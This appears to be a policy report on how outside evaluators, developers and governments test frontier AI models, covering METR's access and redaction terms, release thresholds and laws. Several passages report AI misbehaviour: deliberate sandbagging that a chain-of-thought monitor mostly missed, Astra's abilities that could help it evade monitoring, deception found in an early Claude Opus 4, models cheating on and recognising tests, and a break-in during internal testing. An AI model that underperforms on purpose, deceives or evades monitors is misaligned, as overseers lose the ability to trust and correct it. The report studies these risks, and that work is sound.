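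"Employee-like" access still has limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models in its largest project at Anthropic so far, which ended that month. Some METR reviews don't involve employee-like access at all. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. It came out five days after the announcement, so a reader could easily have assumed that METR had checked the report against Anthropic's records.

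### Who can stop publication

METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. As *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains, METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

By the time METR reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, it could publish once OpenAI's communications and legal team had reviewed and approved the text. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it reported that the review of the Sol text changed none of its conclusions. METR could freely publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

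Readers can't easily tell whether OpenAI would ever have used that right, because they see only the published reports, which might not show that a conclusion had been blocked.

METR had more independence when it produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could redact their own information but had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

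However, any of the four could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR explains that it needs good working relationships with the companies. These compromises are understandable, and METR deserves credit for listing them, but they probably make the companies look somewhat better than they would in a fully independent report.

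Anthropic's power to veto or redact reviews still varied from one review to another in autumn 2026. It could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it made no redactions. Under the newer arrangement that Сизов describes, Anthropic has no veto and can redact only material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

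### Most of the best evidence redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important test so far of how well such terms work. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on better AI. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one in the October announcement. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

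Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

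Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to protect confidential details that could help competitors move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It had to leave out key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The main evidence left for the public is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows Anthropic's progress since October 2025 as 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. From the public data alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that progress had barely sped up. To accept "about twice as fast" with any confidence, the reader has to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that outsiders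 cannot check. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team changed their minds after seeing the evidence, which is some reason to trust their conclusion. However, METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

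Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also plausible. Details of which methods sped up its research would be very useful to competitors, and if faster AI development is dangerous, helping them catch up could be harmful as well as expensive. But a company could use the same argument to withhold almost any embarrassing fact about how it builds its models. The conclusion matched Anthropic's public statements, so its publication is weak evidence that Anthropic would allow an unwelcome one to be published.

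Better evidence comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also criticised a staff survey for its small sample and question framing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So far, METR has evidently been able to disagree with Anthropic in public and keep working there, though it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

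### Who chooses what to test and what to show

Halfway through the research assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and could say publicly that the check had been dropped. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR itself left out the risk that a model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, partly because a convincing assessment might have required much deeper cooperation with the company. In both cases, the developer's control over access limited the questions METR could answer.

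Developers have had a more direct way to influence results on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a rating similar to Elo. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on Arena and published only the result they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

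Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if the model versions are equally good. If each version's rating has a standard error of 10 points, the higher-scoring of two equally good versions will on average appear about 6 points better than it is, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20. In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the top version's lead is real.

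Singh and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A company can use this data to train models that Arena's users prefer, which may not make the models better at anything else.

Arena replied that private testing was open to any developer under a public policy, so a company that submitted more versions was not treating the others unfairly. It also disputed some of the study's figures. The reply is partly convincing. Trying out versions on users is a normal way to improve a product, and if Arena rates the released model only on new votes, the inflation from lucky scores disappears. But the companies with the most versions to test still get the most practice, and a reader who sees one good score can't tell how many worse ones the company kept private.

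Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 was a clearer case of selective reporting. Meta advertised a second-place ranking on Arena for an experimental version tuned for conversation, while the downloadable version later ranked around 30th. Meta had labelled the higher-ranked version as experimental, but many readers missed this. Arena said Meta had interpreted its policy differently than Arena expected, and then tightened its rules.

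Singh and colleagues proposed limiting each company to a few private versions and publishing all their scores. Arena objected to publishing scores for unreleased models because nobody else can check them. Arena could instead publish only the number of versions each company tested, which would help readers judge how sceptical to be.

### Proposed remedies

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared standard makes it easier for a small nonprofit to refuse bad terms, since it can point to a rule that others follow. But a developer can still hire an evaluator that ignores the standard. If every evaluation had to be announced when it began, readers would notice if no report followed.

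Accreditation would go further, because an outside body would license evaluators and could remove the licence of any that broke its rules, as happens with accountants. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has settled methods for measuring it. An accreditor could check that an evaluator has no financial conflicts and reports its access honestly, but it would have little basis for certifying that the evaluator's conclusions about such risks are reliable. Strict rules on personal ties, like those Gyges has in mind, would also exclude many of the few people who can do the work.

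With pooled funding, developers or donors pay into a common fund and someone else chooses the evaluators. No developer could then reward a friendly evaluator or stop paying a critical one. METR already gets some of its money from pooled philanthropic funds. Developers that pay into a fund could still try to influence whoever runs it, and they could stop contributing if payment is voluntary. Pooled funding also wouldn't have solved METR's problem with redaction in November.

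Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted evidence, and wants Congress to see the full METR report. A subpoena wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill, but members of Congress would need expert help to interpret the evidence, and Anthropic would worry about leaks to competitors. A second team of evaluators could check METR's conclusion with less risk of a leak, as long as Anthropic didn't choose the team and its members were bound to secrecy but free to say whether they agreed.

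## How do outside results enter a developer's decision to release a model?

Even an outside evaluator with full access and freedom to publish can only supply evidence, and the developer decides whether to release the model. It usually does so under a safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders, test how close the model is to a threshold. The developer then releases the model as usual, adds safeguards, limits who can use it, or waits.

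OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are good enough.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must approve the risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

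### How a score becomes a classification

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes how OpenAI assesses biological risk. OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI can't test that directly, so it uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and sets a threshold for each based on how human experts performed.

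| Test | Line | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, since a user who got around the refusals might get the correct answer from the model. This put Astra above the threshold on three tests instead of two, and as a precaution OpenAI classed it as High. But the thresholds are only "indicative", and there is no published rule for how many a model must exceed.

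A low score is less conclusive than a high one, because the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the model's chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. It has no evidence that Astra did this in its real tests, but a score below a threshold is now less reassuring than it was a few months ago.

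### Thresholds for automated AI research

All three leading American developers have thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. The Google DeepMind entries below come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
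| Anthropic | None | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI probably doubles the pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | A model could do all the work of any AI research team at Google at about the same cost |

Anthropic's doubling refers to how fast models improve, not how much each researcher gets done. If more computing power and better methods normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would give an 81-fold gain, or two years' progress in one. The doubling must also plausibly come largely from automation, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

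The companies' thresholds are far apart. If AI tripled a developer's rate of progress, the developer would be well past Anthropic's threshold but could still be below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

### METR's conclusions, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 5.5

In August 2025 METR assessed whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, surviving on its own outside human control, or sabotaging an AI company. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, far below what METR thought the first two threats would require. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the score wasn't misleading.

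That November, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also tried to cover models that OpenAI had not yet built. It estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model about two months before the release. Its pessimistic projection, at the 97.5th percentile, was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours.

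METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for a model to cause a catastrophe. Such a model would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks like rebuilding a video game just by interacting with it. METR was checking whether a model could speed up AI research tenfold, and people can't work ten times as fast if checking the AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves. Agents also tended to do worse in ordinary work than on METR's tasks.

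The projection seems to have held for OpenAI, since METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026 was 11.3 hours. But the projection didn't cover other companies, and in May METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, using a newer version of the test. By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week. METR can therefore no longer use a horizon below 20 hours as an argument that these models are safe, though their longer horizons don't show that they are dangerous.

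Because of cheating, METR had to assess Sol using the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This conclusion was probably right, because the Critical threshold is very high. But a test before release is most valuable when a model breaks the trend, and an evaluator who relies on the trend is likely to miss such a model.

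Anthropic's models had also become too capable for METR's tasks to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

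In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 using ten business days of API access and five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR assessed whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

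Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of progress because of AI, and called the findings of a ten-day external test "consistent with this determination". That may be accurate, but the test's agreement with the company's much larger body of evidence adds little.

### How close Anthropic is to its threshold

METR's deeper investigation, finished in October, made it much harder to settle whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

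METR's own estimate for October was about two, and it thought AI was the main cause. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. These findings match the three parts of Anthropic's definition fairly closely, although each is uncertain.

Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra did not take part in METR's investigation or see the redacted evidence. Both positions are defensible because METR's range of plausible values extends well below and above two.

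Crossing the threshold wouldn't require Anthropic to stop releasing models. The company would have to obtain a full outside review of any risk report with important redactions, and it plans much stronger security and monitoring. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy was stricter, because Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

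Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It still promises to delay development and release as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Several companies have models of similar capability, so that condition is unlikely to be met.

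### What government institutes and security firms tested

According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the US government's CAISI tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities before OpenAI released it in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute tested its cyber abilities, but no outsider tested self-improvement. For Astra, OpenAI itself ran all five self-improvement tests in the system card and used them to place Astra below High.

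The British institute examined whether people could still monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. Without writing any reasoning down, Astra solved competition mathematics problems with a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It also followed instructions about what its chain of thought should contain in 93% of cases, up from 48%. The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. With limited time, the institute couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra would succeed in evading it.

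OpenAI listed reduced monitorability among the most important safety facts about the launch and released the model. It defended the release by saying that the worrying results came largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. OpenAI doesn't say in the system card whether the institute's findings influenced that decision.

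Some government results come out too late to affect a release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four Anthropic and OpenAI models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. It came out in April 2026, more than six months after two of the models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, went on sale.

A developer's own tests can count for much more than outside results, as Astra's cyber classification shows. To be Critical, a model must be able to attack well-protected ("hardened") systems without human help. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, it broke into the official version of the browser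 after 41 hours in total and took control of the operating system within 12 hours. These results pointed to a Critical classification, which Irregular's results alone would not have settled.

### Has an outside result ever held back a release?

There is no clear public case of a developer delaying, restricting or stopping a release because of an outside evaluator's capability score. The closest cases involve the developer's own tests, an incident, or outside evidence about something other than capability.

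| Case | What the developer did | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Trained it further and released a later version | Apollo Research found frequent deception and advised against release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Gave it only to selected organisations | Mainly Anthropic's own tests of its hacking ability |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Paused some internal work and training | OpenAI's tests, expert assessments and the Hugging Face break-in |
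| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Released it with stronger safeguards | OpenAI's tests, with support from Irregular |

Apollo's advice in 2025 is the best example of an outsider affecting a release. But the advice concerned how the model behaved, and Anthropic had also found problems with that version on its own.

METR tested Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research before the model's release, but the results do not explain why Anthropic withheld it from the public. A page of notes on the system card, titled *METR*, reports that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test these ideas. METR also found that the model showed poor judgment and drew overconfident conclusions.

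The August pause is better documented. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It cited recent internal evaluations and expert assessments but did not name the experts. Testing by governments and outside safety organisations was still to come. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules.

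OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's highest threshold therefore led to costly new safeguards and a short interruption, but not a long delay.

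Outside reviews have changed what developers write. In March 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, a month after the report came out, and Anthropic had by then prepared a revised version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised another Anthropic report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and Anthropic planned to change that report too. Opus 4.6 was already in public use before either review appeared.

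CAISI has published little about most of its evaluations, and companies rarely explain how they weighed each piece of evidence. A private warning from an evaluator might have led a company to add a safeguard or wait a week without this becoming public. The lack of a public example of outside scores affecting a release is therefore only moderate evidence that they have no effect, though developers would have good reason to publicise one.

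### Too little time, too late

Ten business days is very little time to test whether a model can do work that takes people weeks. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. More time doesn't always produce a clear result, though. METR's deepest investigation took 11 weeks, and its estimate still ranged from below Anthropic's threshold to above it.

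A long gap between testing and publication can also leave a result out of date. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September. METR considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks a program can check, and unlikely to automate AI research fully. By publication, METR had finished its deeper study of Anthropic and referred readers to it in the summary.

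A more basic problem is that developers use models internally before releasing them. A model can speed up research or sabotage a company's systems without being released, and a test just before launch comes too late to prevent that. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing.

Developers have accepted much of this criticism. OpenAI now requires new models of Astra's class to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, separately from its launches. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. METR proposes going further by having outsiders regularly assess how much AI is speeding up a company's research and whether its internal agents could get away with serious harm. Regular assessments fit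 the risk much better than a test tied to a launch date.

### Vague thresholds and who decides

After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if this attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems without saying how many, so no test result could have settled the dispute.

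The thresholds for AI research are no clearer. OpenAI doesn't define how good a superhuman research scientist must be. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it wanted. In its current policy, the company argues that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable, since evaluators have had to retire many fixed tests within a year or two. But without such tests, the company has to interpret its own rule while under pressure to launch.

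A company sometimes interprets its rules against its own interests. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical based on a few attacks, though it could have argued that they didn't amount to "many" systems. It then judged its own safeguards sufficient, based on an internal report that the public can see only in summary. Its framework also allows it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

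The essay on OpenAI's red line argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold. They would need clearer definitions and far more access than a few days with an API. Anthropic's policy similarly says that, in the long run, it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

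## How do governments and laws use evaluation results?

For now, developers decide whether their own models have crossed a capability threshold. Governments use test results mainly to learn how fast AI is improving and to compare their own country's models with foreign ones. A growing number of laws and agreements deal with outside evaluation, but few require anyone to test what a model can do.

### Reports for policymakers

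UK AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says it had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the public report of December 2025 was meant to counter hype and misinformation.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures AI agents mainly by the length of the tasks they can complete. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that take an expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded more than 40% of the time. Using METR's method, the institute found that the 50% time horizon in cybersecurity, the length of task that models complete half the time, had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour, doubling roughly every eight months. The task lengths are experts' estimates,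 not measured times.

The report relies partly on open-ended laboratory questions to assess reasoning. People with PhDs scored 38% on the biology questions, and the best model did about 60% better, scoring roughly 61%.

UK AISI warns that it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't always build a special harness. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the harness raised a model's cyber score by nearly ten percentage points. UK AISI also doesn't name any models or companies in its report, and it keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret. A minister can use the report to see the direction and rough speed of progress, but not to make decisions about a particular company's model.

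The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries support. The report summarises other people's results instead of running tests. Its February 2026 edition cites gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It estimates that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, which is close to METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5, but says models still fail at some simple tasks. It also says that evaluators could miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

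The numbers in both reports are now badly out of date, but legislators can still use the International AI Safety Report's general argument because it doesn't rely on any particular score. A California State Assembly analysis quotes the report's warning that early action on limited evidence might prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared.

### American tests of Chinese models

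The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for federal evaluation of foreign AI systems, as CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* notes. CAISI began that September with three DeepSeek models and concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. It has since evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

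Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, is the most detailed on overall ability. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
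| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three school mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and first reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to rule out setup mistakes. For the agent tasks, it used a simple harness from Inspect, the British institute's testing software. It limited each task to one million tokens, or 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified, and weighted input tokens much less than output tokens.

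CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of the item response theory behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gave each of the five fields equal weight. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

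CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but it scored 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

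*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed two weeks later. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks on flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did in about 20.

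Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the researcher Chris McGuire contrasts that claim with the joint assessment. The assessment is strong evidence about hacking, but it covers nothing else, so it can't show how Kimi K3 compares in mathematics or office work.

### Can a government fairly judge its rivals' models?

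CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in American companies doing well. Most of CAISI's published model evaluations concern Chinese models. A sceptic could question its finding that American models are best on PortBench, because the tasks are secret and nobody outside the US government can run the test or check the results.

The measured gap between DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The two models did about equally well in science and mathematics, where nearly every model scores close to the maximum. Almost all of the gap comes from hacking, programming and grid puzzles. In DeepSeek V4's overall score, the grid puzzles carry as much weight as the three mathematics competitions combined. An evaluator who gave more weight to mathematics would have found a smaller gap.

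Still, CAISI's main conclusion is probably right. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheap even though it had criticised DeepSeek on cost in its first evaluation. DeepSeek V4 also did badly on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles, which a nonprofit wrote. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Britain is a close American ally, so an evaluation by a neutral country would be more convincing.

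In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. That doesn't necessarily contradict a lag of several months. On GPQA Diamond, for example, CAISI measured a gap of only one point between DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6, because both had nearly saturated the test.

American politicians can distrust a model even when it scores well. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed near-frontier performance as one reason American companies adopt Chinese models. It warned that these models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee recommends barring them from federal contract work, according to The Record.

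The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major model release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of the think tank's report, with an introduction that treats such security threats as a pretext for suppressing China. The 72-hour deadline is impractical, since the Kimi K3 assessment took a week and covered only hacking, and the broader GLM-5.2 assessment took three weeks.

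### What the laws and agreements require

Only the European Union's Code of Practice clearly requires outsiders to test what a model can do. The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group the European Commission describes as small. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. The act itself requires these providers to evaluate their models, but not to use outsiders.

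A chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes outside evaluation the default. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, qualified independent evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk unless the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must get adequate access. This can include the model's internal signals, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, which is much more than most evaluators get today.

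The first exception could become large. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whether a model counts as "similarly safe" depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. A developer whose new model scores about the same as an older one may therefore avoid outside testing, which gives it a reason to prefer benchmarks that show little improvement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they must also disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any", so a company that used none can comply by saying so. The law firm ZwillGen says a developer can meet these reporting duties with an ordinary system card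 and can redact trade secrets. The state can fine a company for violating its own framework, but the company decides what the framework contains.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers' safety measures subject to third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither of its main duties for developers above the same revenue line involves an outside test. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists these duties as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

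The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The leading companies release several models a year, so an annual audit of the company can't guarantee that an outsider tests each model before people use it.

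Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before anyone has settled what they should audit against.

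| Text | Must the developer use outsiders? | Must outsiders test the model's abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, where they bear on systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | No, but it must disclose whether it did | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Not under its main duties | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Not before each release |
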